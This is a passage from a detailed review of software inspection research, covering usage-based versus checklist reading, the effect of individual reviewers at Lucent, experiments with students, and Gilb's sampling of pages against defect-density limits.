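Checklist readers found roughly a quarter of the defects in every class. Readers with use cases found more of the serious defects and probably fewer of the minor ones, and 21 percent more defects in total. With the invented figures from the earlier example, they would have saved about 60 percent more hours than checklist readers.

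They also found significantly more defects per hour, both overall (p = 0.04) and in class A (p = 0.01). The article claims a significant difference for class B as well, but the p-value in its table is 0.15.

Together, the readers with use cases found all 13 class A defects, and the checklist readers found 11. Thelin and colleagues also pooled individual readers' defect lists to form nominal teams of two to six. Teams with use cases did better than checklist teams at every size. Teams that mixed the two methods did slightly better than use-case teams only in the share of all defects found, and only with five or six people.

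The checklist group had the advantage of practising with its actual checklist the day before, whereas the other group hadn't seen its use cases. But the use cases gave their readers a second description of how the system should behave. The researchers also found no industrial checklist for this kind of design, so they adapted one from earlier experiments. A company with a well-tuned checklist might therefore see a smaller gap.

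In a third experiment, with 82 participants at two sites, Thelin, Runeson and colleagues (2002) gave some readers complete use cases and others only the purpose of each one, leaving them to work out the steps themselves. Readers with complete use cases did better. This goes against the explanation that perspective-based readers benefit from building something themselves, at least when someone else can build it in advance.

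### A requirements document gave a different result

In *Usage-Based Reading for Inspections of Requirements*, Erlansson, Thelin and Höst (2002) tried the method on a 10-page requirements document for the same taxi system. Of 29 students at Lund, 15 used the 24 ranked use cases and 14 used a very short checklist. They worked at home for up to about two hours and recorded their own time.

Readers with use cases and readers with a checklist found about equally many class A defects. The use-case readers found significantly more class B defects and fewer class C defects, and most found none in class C. But they took much longer, so the checklist readers found severe defects at a higher rate. A 2003 chapter, *Experimentation with usage-based reading*, by Thelin, Erlansson and colleagues, also reports that usage-based reading had no advantage over a checklist for requirements. It probably describes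 the same experiment, since Erlansson and Höst co-wrote it.

Erlansson and colleagues suggested that the ten extra pages of use cases had overloaded the readers, who had received no training. Most class A defects were missing requirements or conflicts between requirements, and finding these can require comparing distant parts of the document.

The scoring may also have put the method at a disadvantage. The researchers discarded five reports because the requirements conflicted only with the use cases, not with each other. These reports presumably came from the one group that had the use cases. But a requirement that contradicts what users need to do may well be wrong. A design inspection avoids this problem because inspectors can use the requirements to settle such conflicts.

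### Who repeated the experiments

Thelin, Andersson and colleagues (2004) replicated the checklist comparison in *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* and confirmed the earlier result. The replication was largely the work of the original researchers, including Thelin and Runeson.

Rainer and Pedersen, at the University of Hertfordshire, were outsiders, but they used the Lund materials and had only seven volunteers, all students in Oslo. They couldn't form a checklist group, so they could test only whether other readers with the same use cases get similar results, not whether use cases are better than a checklist. The Oslo students found 42 percent of the class A defects on average, almost exactly the Blekinge figure.

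Evidence Factory, a website that combines results from software engineering research, brought together four studies of design inspection, including the first experiment, the checklist comparison and its replication. The combined effect was positive. It was strongest for crucial defects, which the method is meant to find, but the results for those were also the least consistent between studies.

### When the clock stops

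Usage-based reading should help most when readers can't finish. The Blekinge experiment hardly tested this, because readers were allowed 165 minutes but stopped on average after 130 with use cases and 140 with the checklist. A tighter limit might have widened the gap between the groups. Checklist readers took 74 minutes on average to report their first defect and use-case readers took 54, partly because the checklist readers spent longer on preparation.

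The Oslo students show what extra time can do. They spent less time preparing than the Blekinge students and about 45 minutes longer inspecting.

| | Blekinge, ranked use cases | Oslo, ranked use cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes inspecting | 77 | 122 |
| Class A found | 43% | 42% |
| Class B found | 31% | 43% |
| Class C found | 18% | 36% |

The Oslo students found no more of the serious defects than the other group, but many more of the less serious ones. That fits the idea that readers deal with the important functions first, although the two groups may also have differed in skill. The times the Oslo students logged give some further support, since class A defects made up 24 of the 56 defects they found in the first hour of inspecting and 14 of the 52 they found later. But they also found 17 of their 28 class C defects in that first hour, so following an important use case doesn't keep a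 reader from stopping at trivial errors on the way.

The result of comparing two reading methods can depend on when the researchers stop counting defects. Winkler, Biffl and Faderl (2010), in *Investigating the Temporal Behavior of Defect Detection in Software Inspection*, had 41 master's students in Vienna inspect a taxi system with 60 planted defects, in two sessions of up to five hours. Some used ordinary usage-based reading, while others also wrote test cases from the use cases as they read. In the first session, the ordinary readers were most productive in the first hour and the test writers in the second. Both groups ended with similar shares of the critical and important defects, so a two-hour limit would have made ordinary reading look better than the five-hour limit did. In the second session, on another part of the system, the test writers were ahead for the first two hours, perhaps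 because they had learned to look for defects first and write the tests afterwards.

### Bad rankings and missing use cases

In these experiments, two of the researchers' colleagues at Lund ranked the use cases, rather than taxi drivers or operators. Other people associated with the project then classified the defects by importance to users. If the two groups agreed on what matters, the ranking directed readers towards the defects that counted most in the scoring. The experiments therefore show that a ranking can steer readers, but not that a company's ranking will match what its users turn out to need.

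A wrong ranking can be worse than none. Suppose readers have time for 10 of 24 use cases. In random order, each use case has a 42 percent chance of being among those 10. If the ranking wrongly places an important one 20th, no reader who follows that list will reach it. A moderator could reduce this risk by asking one reader to start halfway down.

Even a perfect ranking can't help readers find defects that no use case touches. If the central computer loses all waiting orders when it restarts, the defect is serious, but it won't come up in a list of what drivers and operators do. In the taxi design, the Blekinge and Oslo readers with use cases all missed the same two defects, one of class B and one of class C. Nobody has established whether the use cases bypassed these defects or the defects were just hard to see.

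Some of the Blekinge students suggested using both a checklist and the use cases. A team could also give one reader a checklist about restarts, security and other matters outside the use cases, and give the other readers the use cases. The Blekinge data on mixed teams only slightly support this, but the checklist those teams used wasn't designed to cover what the use cases leave out.

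## Individual ability, experience and the use of students in experiments

Readers given the same instructions still differ widely. For example, the rate at which Hatton's engineers found faults varied by a factor of ten. If individuals differ that much, a company may gain more from choosing its inspectors well than from changing how they read.

### What explained the differences at Lucent

The most detailed evidence comes from the compiler project at Lucent. Porter and colleagues varied the size and number of inspection teams there, but results also varied widely between inspections that used the same arrangement. They therefore re-examined the 88 inspections to see how much the results depended on the code, its author and its reviewers.

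Porter and colleagues used a regression for count data to predict the number of true defects an inspection would record. The candidate factors included the size of the code, its author, the part of the compiler it belonged to, the phase of the project, and whether each of the 11 regular reviewers took part. A stepwise procedure added and dropped factors until four remained: size, part of the compiler, whether reviewer B took part, and whether reviewer F took part. The researchers then put the experimental arrangements back into the model for comparison. The shares in the table are each factor's sum of squares divided by the total, and are approximate because the factors overlap.

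| Factor | Sum of squares | Share of variation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 59.6 | 16% | under 0.0001 |
| Part of the compiler | 43.8 | 12% | 0.03 |
| Reviewer F present | 34.7 | 9% | 0.0005 |
| Reviewer B present | 32.6 | 9% | 0.0007 |
| Repairs between sessions | 4.0 | 1% | 0.22 |
| Team size | 2.7 | 1% | 0.61 |
| Number of sessions | 1.1 | under 1% | 0.51 |
| Unexplained | 192.1 | 52% | |

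Porter and Votta, in *What Makes Inspections Work?*, round this to 50 percent for the code and reviewers and 3 percent for the structure of the inspection.

The 50 percent overstates how much depends on who reads the code, because it includes the first two rows, which describe the code itself. Long or difficult code gives any team more defects to find. The two reviewers account for about 18 percent, still more than eight times as much as the three structural factors together. The 18 percent may be too high, because the procedure picked the two reviewers out of 11 who made the clearest difference in these data, and some of that difference was probably luck. It may also be too low, because the unexplained half includes smaller differences among the other nine.

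The final model leaves out who wrote the code because the analysis couldn't separate the effects of authors from those of components. One developer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces of code for the symbol table, the component with the fewest defects. That developer may have been careful, or the symbol table may have been easy. Project phase also overlapped with both author and component.

When two separate pairs read the same code, they usually found nearly the same number of defects, which suggests that the code often mattered more than the choice of pair. Reviewers who raised many issues were not necessarily good reviewers. J and K raised many, but their colleagues dismissed most of them in the meeting, and most of the issues E and G raised concerned maintenance and style.

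Effort could also explain part of a reviewer's advantage. Laitenberger and colleagues found that preparation hours were strongly associated with defects found in Lucent's reviews in Nuremberg. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model, reasoning that finding defects also makes preparation longer. If reviewer F spent more time on the code, the model would attribute to F's ability a result that anyone might have achieved by reading for longer.

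Porter and colleagues took the results as support for their earlier view that better reading techniques promise more than further reorganisation. Their data support the claim about reorganisation better than the claim about techniques, because none of the reviewers had a checklist or an assigned role, so the analysis could not compare techniques. Reviewer F may have used a method that others could learn, known the compiler better, or just been good at this kind of work. The researchers suggested studying how the best reviewers read, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

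### How strong readers can hide a modest effect of technique

A factor can explain little of the variation in results and still be worth changing. Suppose readers find 40 percent of the defects on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a new technique raises every reader's rate by 5 points. If half the readers use it, the technique accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation, about the same share as process structure at Lucent, but an organisation that adopted it would find an eighth more defects.

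An experiment with two separate groups would need about 280 readers in total to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect of this size. In small experiments, one person can noticeably change the results. In a group of ten, one reader who finds 80 percent of the defects instead of 40 percent raises the group's average by 4 percentage points.

The usual remedy is to have each person use both techniques, which removes most of this noise. If a person's score typically varies by 8 points from one document to the next, about 40 readers would be enough in the example.

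At Lucent, Porter and colleagues removed the effect of the reviewers statistically and still found no significant difference between the arrangements, which strengthens their original finding. The project dropped single-session inspections by a lone reviewer because they found too little. By chance, reviewer F carried out none of the seven, so some of the poor result for lone reviewers may reflect who they were.

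### The theory that expertise decides

Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, gave a theoretical reason to expect individual reviewers to have a large effect. They applied research on small groups to software reviews and identified individuals' task expertise as the main driver of performance. Task expertise here means skill at finding defects in a certain kind of document, which may have little to do with rank or years of service.

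Hungerford and Hevner (1997), in *Team Synergy in Software Inspections*, distinguish questions of judgment from questions with a demonstrably correct answer, and put nearly all decisions about whether software is correct in the second category. A group generally answers such questions correctly if one of its members proposes the right answer. A team's result therefore depends mostly on whether someone in the team can see the defect, and much less on how well the members interact. Bottger had similarly observed that researchers studying small groups had concentrated on interaction, although few studies showed that training in group dynamics improved results.

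If the theory is right, managers should concentrate on choosing and training readers, and meetings will produce few new findings. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, a 2000 thesis by Land, one of the theory's four originators, reports two experiments with COBOL programs that fit this prediction. Groups that met found more true defects than their average member but no more than nominal groups, though they did filter out false alarms. Defects that two or more people had found independently were likely to survive the meeting. Assigning the roles of moderator, reader and recorder helped only a little, mainly by reducing losses.

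These experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test its central claim. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's expertise before the inspection and check whether it predicts the defects they find. If they identify the experts by looking at who found the most defects, the results can't contradict the theory. Land's participants also had little ability overall, so there were probably few experts to compare with the rest.

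The theory would be weakened if a prior measure of reading skill failed to predict defect detection, or if teams regularly found more defects by meeting than the same people found by pooling their separate lists. A reading procedure that brought weak readers up to the level of strong ones would also weaken it, because technique would then matter more than expertise.

Hungerford and Hevner describe tests in 25 university courses that 222 groups took together after each member had taken them alone. Of these groups, 215 outscored their best member, and on average the groups scored 8.8 percent higher than their best member. This doesn't show that the theory is wrong, because a group whose members know different things can beat its best member simply by combining what they know, just as a nominal team finds more than its best reader. To contradict the theory, the groups would have to score higher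 than their members' pooled knowledge would allow, and comparing them with their best member can't show that.

*An Extension of the Behavioral Theory of Group Performance in Software Development* (Land, Wong and Jeffery, 2003) later extended the theory to include the quality of the document, the prescribed review process and a more detailed account of the inspectors' characteristics. The Lucent analysis suggests that leaving out the document, at least, had been a mistake. The additions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because they provide more ways to explain a disappointing result.

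### Whether training and years of experience predict detection

An organisation that wants to choose good readers needs a criterion it can check in advance, and the most obvious one is experience. Wong and Wilson (2003), in *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?*, asked 192 information systems undergraduates in Sydney to spend an hour looking for defects in a design document. About a quarter had reviewed software before, and just over half had worked in the software industry.

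Students with more reviewing experience found slightly more true defects (r = 0.18), which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation for industry work experience was practically zero (r = 0.05). Wong and Wilson describe the industry correlation as significant, but with 192 people it would have to be about three times as large.

Wong and Wilson also tested the claim by Sauer and colleagues that training improves performance, and appear to have reported the same experiment again in *Does Task Training Really Affect Group Performance?* They found no significant benefit for individuals. In the four-person meetings that followed, training was associated with a worse balance of true defects to mistaken or incomplete reports. However, the correlation between training and the true defects people found alone was 0.21, larger than the correlation they called significant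 for reviewing experience. It could be non-significant only if they calculated it from fewer people, probably the 36 who had received any training. In that case, they compared people with more and less training, but not trained people with untrained people. The trained students had an average of 2.5 hours of training.

This is therefore weak evidence against training and only slightly better evidence about experience. The students averaged three months of reviewing experience and 11 months in industry, so the experiment can't show the effect of ten years' experience.

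The 11 Lucent reviewers were at the other end of the range. All had at least five years at the organisation, similar backgrounds and inspection training, yet two of them still stood out in every model. Porter and colleagues had no measure of experience to put in the model, but their reviewers' similar careers suggest that years of service are a poor way to identify the best readers once everybody has a few. A trial inspection of a document with known defects would probably be a better way for a manager to identify them.

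### Memory, spatial ability and diagrams

Psychological tests may also predict who will read well. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, tried two on 38 master's students in software engineering in Madrid. In the working memory test, students saw two to five numbers one at a time, with an equation to check after each, and then had to recall the numbers in order. In the mental rotation test, they saw a three-dimensional object and had to pick which of four images showed the same object rotated.

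Each student then inspected requirements for two simple video games, a week apart, using a 15-item checklist. The student had only the text for one inspection and also had a UML sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, for the other. The students had to name each requirement that broke a checklist item and explain why.

Broccia and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported issues that are real with the share of real issues that the reader reported. One document had 96 known issues. A student who reported 50 issues, 40 of them real, would have 80 percent on the first measure and 42 percent on the second, for an F1 score of 0.55. The average F1 score was 0.47 with text alone and 0.46 with diagrams.

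Neither working memory nor mental rotation predicted detection by itself, and each explained less than half a percent of the variation. Broccia and colleagues instead emphasise a three-way interaction, in which students who scored high on both tests detected issues less accurately when they had diagrams. They suggest that the diagrams overloaded these students by giving them more to process.

The evidence for that interaction is thin. Its p-value was 0.077, which is significant at the study's threshold of 0.1 but not at the usual 0.05. According to the published coefficients, a diagram raises the F1 score of a student with perfect rotation by about 0.05 if the student's working memory score is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowers it by 0.10 if working memory is perfect. For a student with a rotation score of 0.8, the diagram lowers F1 by 0.09 at a working memory score of 0.6 and raises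 it by 0.20 at a perfect one. This reversal depends on the few students whose rotation scores were well below 1, as at least half the students had a perfect score.

The interaction for the quality of the explanations was much stronger (p = 0.001) and in the opposite direction, with diagrams helping students who scored high on both. But the typical student had the maximum score for explanations with or without diagrams, which left little room for a difference. Broccia and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow range of rotation scores is a critical limitation.

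After allowing for the memory and rotation tests and the other factors, they estimated the variance between students at 0.0074 and called it low. But the total variance of the F1 scores was about 0.017, so lasting differences between students account for over 40 percent of it. Some students were consistently better at detecting issues, and the two tests did not identify them. An earlier experiment by Sharif and colleagues on UML diagrams also found only weak and inconsistent links between these two abilities and detection.

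### Students in place of professionals

If individual readers matter this much, it also matters that many of the readers in these experiments were students. At least 13 of the experiments on reading instructions discussed so far used students, including nearly all of those on usage-based reading, and about six used professionals. Students are easy to recruit in large numbers, whereas a company loses working days when it lends its developers.

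Few researchers have compared students and professionals directly, and the best-known comparison wasn't about inspection. In *Using Students as Subjects*, Höst, Regnell and Wohlin (2000) asked both groups to judge how ten factors affect the time a software project takes. They found only minor differences and concluded that students can stand in for professionals under certain conditions. But students and professionals who agree about these factors may still differ in their ability to find a contradiction in a specification.

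*Using Students as Experiment Subjects* (Runeson, 2003) compares first-year students, graduate students and people in industry, using data from the Personal Software Process. All three groups improved in much the same way during the course. The first-year students varied more and took longer over the tasks than the graduate students.

In 2018 the argument became more general. In *Empirical software engineering experts on the use of students and professionals in experiments*, Falessi and colleagues drew on a survey and a discussion among 65 researchers. They argued that neither students nor professionals are better in absolute terms, and that researchers should work out which part of the developer population their participants represent. Feldt and colleagues replied with *Four commentaries on the use of students and professionals in empirical software engineering experiments*, in which Sjøberg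 and Bergersen objected that a technique's effect can depend on skill, so an experiment with readers of low to medium skill may favour the wrong technique for industry.

### Which results carry over

Sjøberg and Bergersen's objection is a reason to separate the share of defects that readers find from the difference between two techniques. The share depends on the readers, the document and the time limit, so there is little reason to expect it to be the same elsewhere. The difference may be more stable, because anything that raises or lowers both techniques' scores by the same amount cancels out.

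The experiments on scenarios for requirements inspection compared students and Lucent developers reading the same two specifications. The developers' defect detection rate was about 13 percentage points lower than the students', with or without scenarios, but scenarios raised both groups' rates by 16 or 17 points. Reading twice without a meeting also worked best for both students and professionals.

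The close match between the gains from scenarios is partly luck. The gain in percentage points can't be the same at every skill level, since a reader who already finds 90 percent of the defects can't gain 16 points. The students' rise from 35 to 51 percent roughly doubled their odds of finding a defect. If scenarios multiply the odds by the same factor for everyone, readers who already find 80 percent would rise to 89 percent, a gain of 9 points. The ranking of the techniques would stay the same, but the expected benefit would be nearly halved.

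Even the ranking can change if the technique replaces something that skilled readers already do:

| | Usual way of reading | Step-by-step procedure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| Experienced readers | 55% | 50% | −5 |

In this invented example, the procedure gives novices a method they lacked but slows down experts who already have a better one. An experiment with students would show a large benefit even though the procedure would hurt a company that imposed it on its experts. The results from Lucent's developers suggest that scenarios don't have this problem for requirements. Nobody has checked this for ranked use cases, where the evidence comes almost entirely from students.

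Advice on team size is at greater risk of being wrong when it comes from experiments with students, because the best size depends on the share of defects each reader finds, and extra readers add more when that share is small. If students find fewer defects than professionals would, an experiment with students will overstate the value of a third or fourth reader. If professionals pressed for time find fewer than students, as they did with the requirements specifications, the experiment will understate that value.

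### Short documents, planted defects and nothing at stake

Replacing students with professionals would remove only one of the differences between an experiment and ordinary work. Professionals in experiments usually read the same short documents as students, for a fixed time and with little practice in the method. The Bosch and Lucent developers, for example, took part during training courses.

Documents in experiments are short so that people can finish them in one session, and they contain many defects so that there are enough to count. The short program that Akinola and Osofisan gave their students had an error about every 9 lines, while the Lucent inspections typically found a true defect about every 80 lines. Long stretches without a defect may make readers less attentive, an effect that a short experiment can't reproduce. A longer document also makes it harder to notice contradictions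 between distant passages, which may favour methods that make readers take notes.

When researchers plant the defects, their choice of defects partly determines the absolute detection rates. In the earlier example with easy and hard defects, a single reader finds 40 percent of an even mixture, but would find 55 percent if the researchers planted three easy defects for every hard one. Comparisons between techniques are less affected, provided that the techniques help equally with both kinds. A technique that mainly helps with hard defects will seem to help little in a document with mostly easy ones.

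Short training probably works against the more elaborate methods. The students who used scenarios and those in Madrid had only a few hours of lectures and practice. Anyone can use a list of questions after that, but building test cases or a design from a requirements document takes more practice. Experiments may therefore understate what a team would gain from such methods after a year, though the team might stop following the steps once nobody was watching.

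Participants in experiments also have no stake in the document. They will never have to maintain the program or explain a failure to a customer, and no author is waiting for their comments. At Lucent, the six reviewers who were building the compiler themselves raised more issues on average than the five who worked on other projects, and a very high proportion of the developers' issues concerned maintenance. Porter and colleagues thought that the developers might care more about the code because they would have to keep working with it. Participants without that interest would probably leave many of those problems unreported.

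## Judging a document from a sample of its pages

The methods described so far aim to find more of a document's defects so the author can correct them. Tom Gilb came to regard this as hopeless for most documents. He and his son Kai developed another use for inspection, which they first wrote down in December 2002, according to a comment by Rolf Götz in Modern Analyst. A few people check one to three pages slowly against written rules and estimate the average number of major defects per page. If the estimate exceeds the exit criterion, the whole document goes back to its author. The checkers don't try to clean up the other pages.

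Gilb argues for sampling because inspection misses many defects. In ACCU's *Quality Manifesto*, he estimates that a review or test finds roughly 25 to 75 percent of defects. He also cites Capers Jones's claim that even a series of about 11 reviews and tests would remove at most 95 percent. If a page has 54 major defects, removing 95 percent leaves 2.7. If each inspection finds a third of the remaining defects and the author corrects them all, the count falls from 54 to 36, then to 24, and takes ten inspections to get below one.

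Gilb therefore wants authors to make fewer mistakes, and uses the estimate to show them how many they make. He says his clients cut the number tenfold in about six months, and tenfold again over the next two to three years. In a talk described in *Seven key ideas of real quality assurance* (2010), he conceded only that inspections catch defects earlier, when they cost less to fix.

### Rules, checking and the estimate

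Götz, who used the method for a client, gave his checkers four rules. Each statement had to be unambiguous to its readers, be clear enough to test, and not present an optional design as a requirement. The specification also had to be complete compared with its sources.

Rules like these help inspectors find defects quickly. The invented requirement "The system should respond quickly to most users and store orders in an Oracle database" has three defects in 15 words. Nobody can test "quickly", "most users" could mean several things, and the database is a design choice. A 300-word page written in the same way would have 60 defects.

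Gilb and Gilb designed a 75-minute workshop that goes through the whole procedure:

1. The leader explains the document, the rules and what counts as a defect (10 minutes).
2. Participants check the text and mark each defect as major or minor (20 minutes).
3. They report how many major defects they found (15 minutes).
4. The leader works out the number per 300 words and adds an estimate of the defects that everybody missed (15 minutes).
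5. The group decides whether the document can go to its next user, needs repair or needs a complete rewrite (15 minutes).

For the fourth step, Gilb assumes that a first check finds about a third of the defects. Suppose three checkers log 18 different major defects on one page. The estimated total is 18 × 3 = 54, and 36 would remain if the author corrected all 18. Gilb's limit is 1.0 per page, so the author has to rewrite the document. The assumed third hardly matters here, because 18 defects would be far over the limit even if the checkers had found them all.

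The leader also estimates how much time the project will lose if nobody fixes the document. According to Scrum Inc., Gilb estimates that each major defect causes about 10 hours of extra work, and he told one project's managers to expect 2,000 hours of rework. That implies 200 major defects, which is two pages' worth at the 100 per page he reports for his clients' requirements. At that density, a 50-page document would add 50,000 hours. Projects with bad requirements do overrun, but rarely by that much, so most of the defects he counts as major probably cause less than 10 hours of extra work.

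### Documents close to the limit

The method works much less well when a document is nearly good enough. Suppose it has exactly 1 major defect per page and the checkers find a third of them. They will find one in every three pages on average. If the defects are scattered at random, the chance of finding none in n pages is

e^(−n/3)

If a document averages one defect a page, scattered at random, and checkers find a third of the defects on the pages they read, the chance that they find none is 72 percent for one page, 37 percent for three and 5 percent for nine. They therefore need about nine pages with nothing found to be 95 percent sure that the density is under one defect a page. At the same confidence, a single page with nothing found only rules out densities above about nine.

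Manufacturers have a similar problem when they accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a few. *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a textbook chapter, covers the usual tool, a curve that shows how likely a batch of any given quality is to pass. The same calculation for documents gives the table below. A document passes if its estimated density is below 1, so a single defect found in a sample of one or three pages fails it, while checkers can find two in a sample of nine pages and still pass the document.

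| True major defects per page | Passes on one page | Passes on three pages | Passes on nine pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 61% | 81% |
| 1 | 72% | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 51% | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | under 1% |
| 20 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Checking one page is enough to catch a document with 20 major defects per page, but a document with twice the permitted number passes half the time. Gilb also quotes stricter limits of 0.25 major defects per page, which he attributes to IBM, and 0.10, which he attributes to NASA. To be 95 percent sure that a document meets the IBM limit, checkers would need to find nothing in 36 pages, which would take each of them at least 18 hours at Gilb's reading rate. The NASA limit would require 90 pages and at least 45 hours.

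The assumption that checkers find a third of the defects can also change the result when a document is near the limit. If they find 2 major defects in five pages, the estimate is 1.2 a page and the document fails. If they actually found 60 percent of the defects, the density is 0.67 a page and it should have passed. Gilb's *Seven key ideas of real quality assurance* gives a range of 25 to 40 percent for informal design reviews, which includes a third, but 45 to 80 percent for formal code inspections.

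His book with Graham used a different correction. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, describe it as a rule of thumb that each page still contains roughly as many defects as the checkers found on it. This assumes that checkers find half the defects, so the 18 in the example would imply 36 in all instead of 54. They point out that there is no systematic evidence for the rule. An organisation could work out its own correction by having a second group check some of the same pages, or by counting the defects that turn up later.

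### Clustered defects and the choice of pages

The calculation of nine clean pages assumes that defects are scattered at random. Suppose a 40-page document has 40 major defects, all on four pages. The average is still 1 a page, but nine randomly chosen pages will miss all four bad ones about a third of the time, compared with the 5 percent chance of a clean result when defects are scattered. If the sample is a single bad page, the estimate will be about ten times too high.

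According to Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin's *Sample-Driven Inspections*, Gilb and Graham defend sampling by arguing that the same types of defect recur in different forms throughout a document, so one page or a few will show the pattern. This is plausible for defects that come from writing habits, since an author who writes one untestable requirement has probably written others. It is much less plausible for errors of content, such as a missing function or a contradiction between pages 4 and 37, which may not show up on any single page.

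Götz's client therefore used both approaches. Once a group of specifications had passed the sampled check, the client's experts went through every page in sessions of three to six hours to see whether the content was right. These full reviews cost 20,500 euros, compared with 3,800 for the sampled checks.

The choice of pages also affects the estimate. If authors know which pages the checkers will read, or can choose them, they will polish those pages and the estimate won't reflect the rest of the document. The simplest remedy is for the leader to pick pages at random after the author submits the document. When a document comes back for a second check, the leader should pick new pages, because the author may have corrected only the ones that failed.

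Even when pages are chosen at random, an author can get a bad document through by resubmitting it unchanged. A document with 5 major defects a page has a 19 percent chance of passing each one-page check, so it has a 47 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The leader can guard against this by sampling more pages each time or by combining the results of all the checks.

### Disagreement over what is major

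A limit of 1 major defect a page means little until the checkers agree on what "major" means. Suppose one checker counts 6 major defects on a page and another accepts only 1 of them as major. The estimates are then 18 and 3. Both exceed Gilb's limit, but under the limit of 8 used in Götz's project, the document would fail on the first estimate and pass on the second.

Gilb defines a major defect strictly. In the *Quality Manifesto* he says that stating a design where the document should state a required level of quality is a major defect, and that dozens of these on a page are not uncommon. His clients' 100 major defects on 300 words works out to one for every three words, so checkers must be counting many sentences several times. A third of those 100 is about 33 found per page, more than 250 times as many as inspectors found at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. I suspect that most of the gap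 comes from the definition.

Gilb's limits are hard for other teams to adopt because he doesn't show that IBM and NASA counted major defects the way his clients do. A team that uses NASA's limit of 0.10 with Gilb's definition will reject almost every document.

Götz recommends paying outside consultants by the number of their documents that pass the check, and he also warns of fights over individual defects. Paying this way is likely to cause such fights, because authors who lose money when a defect counts as major have a strong reason to dispute it. Checkers who work with those authors every day have a reason to give way.

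### Götz's project

Evidence from people who don't promote the method is scarce. The most detailed account is Götz's own, from a project in which five business analysts wrote almost 100 use cases covering 16 business processes. He told them to write one or two use cases for each process and submit them immediately, before any misunderstanding could spread. For each check he picked one use case at random and spent up to an hour on it with its author and the test manager.

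The estimated density fell from about 24 defects a page to 8 after 25 checks, which covered about 3 percent of the pages. Each check cut it roughly in half, more than the 30 percent or so that Götz had expected. He puts the savings at 352,000 euros and the cost of checking and rewriting at about 75,000.

Götz calls the savings an educated guess, and nearly all of the cost is a guess too. The fall in density is better evidence, but Götz ran the method, took part in every check and reported the result. He also had no comparison group, and analysts usually improve during the first months of a project anyway.

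Chance must also account for some of the fall. Documents that failed were checked again, and some of them had failed because the randomly chosen use case was worse than the rest. Those documents would tend to score better the second time even if nobody had changed them. The samples were small enough for this to matter. Götz's per-page figures for inspections, costs and savings imply a specification of roughly 190 to 320 pages. Three percent of that is six to ten pages, or less than half a page per check, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the method as sampling one to three pages.

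Nobody on the project measured whether programmers working from the approved specifications had less trouble, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

### Using samples to rank documents

*Sampling in software development* (Runeson, 2008) describes using sampling to decide which parts of a document people should inspect and to estimate how many faults remain. Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin tested a similar idea for projects with too little time to inspect all their documents. Inspectors check a sample of each document, then spend the remaining time on the ones that look worst.

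In one example, five documents contain 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 severe faults. Inspectors read a fifth of each and find 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 faults. They then inspect the rest of the documents with 10 and 20 faults. This wrongly passes over the document with 15, but the inspectors have still read the pages that contain 64 percent of all the faults, with 52 percent of the effort of a full inspection.

Ranking documents is easier than testing them against a limit, because ranking needs no correction for missed defects if checkers find the same share of the defects in every document. Disagreement over which defects are major also matters less if the same people check every document.

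In the simulations, ten documents contained between 10 and 100 faults each, and the team had enough time to inspect five and a half of them. If the team picked documents at random, it would read the pages containing 55 percent of the faults. Reading a 20 percent sample of each document first, and using it to choose which to inspect, typically raised this to 68 percent. The figure fell to 63 percent when Thelin and colleagues made the faults cluster. They had to invent the clustering patterns because they had no data on how faults are spread in real documents.

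They recommend having one reviewer sample 20 to 30 percent of each document, because extra reviewers improved the ranking only slightly. For a 40-page document, that is 8 to 12 pages, several times more than Gilb's one to three.

### Deciding whether to inspect again

Gilb's check has one condition, a maximum density. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich proposed a rule with two conditions for teams that inspect the whole document. It passes only if both hold:

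(estimated total − defects found) / size < maximum density

defects found / estimated total > minimum effectiveness

The first condition tests the document and the second tests the inspection. Suppose a team allows fewer than 0.5 defects per page to remain and wants its inspections to find more than 57 percent. Here are three 10-page documents:

| Found | Estimated total | Left per page | Share found | Decision |
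|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 0.8 | 60% | Inspect again, because too many defects remain |
| 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 43% | Inspect again, because the inspection was weak |
| 8 | 12 | 0.4 | 67% | Pass |

The second condition is useless if the team estimates the total number of defects by tripling the number it found, because the share found is then always a third. The team needs an estimate based on what happened in that inspection.

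The rules also lead to different actions. El Emam and colleagues have people inspect the document again, while Gilb sends it back to the author. A second inspection makes sense for the first document in the table, where finding 60 percent of the remaining 8 defects would leave about 3, but it would waste time on a document with 54 major defects a page.

Few organisations use either rule. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything. Nalbant (2005), in *An Evaluation of the Reinspection Decision Policies for Software Code Inspections*, noted that no earlier study had reported the results of using different policies.

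An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, but the team estimates the total at 24 and concludes that it has found 83 percent instead of 67 percent. Both figures are above a 57 percent threshold, so the document rightly passes. As with Gilb's check, errors matter mostly when the result is close to the limit.

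Even so, with two inspectors and their preferred capture-recapture estimator, fewer than 70 percent of the decisions were correct in 40 of the 48 situations they simulated at that threshold. In the other eight, passing every document would have done at least as well. The estimator beat that policy in 39 situations, but mostly because passing every document was so often wrong.

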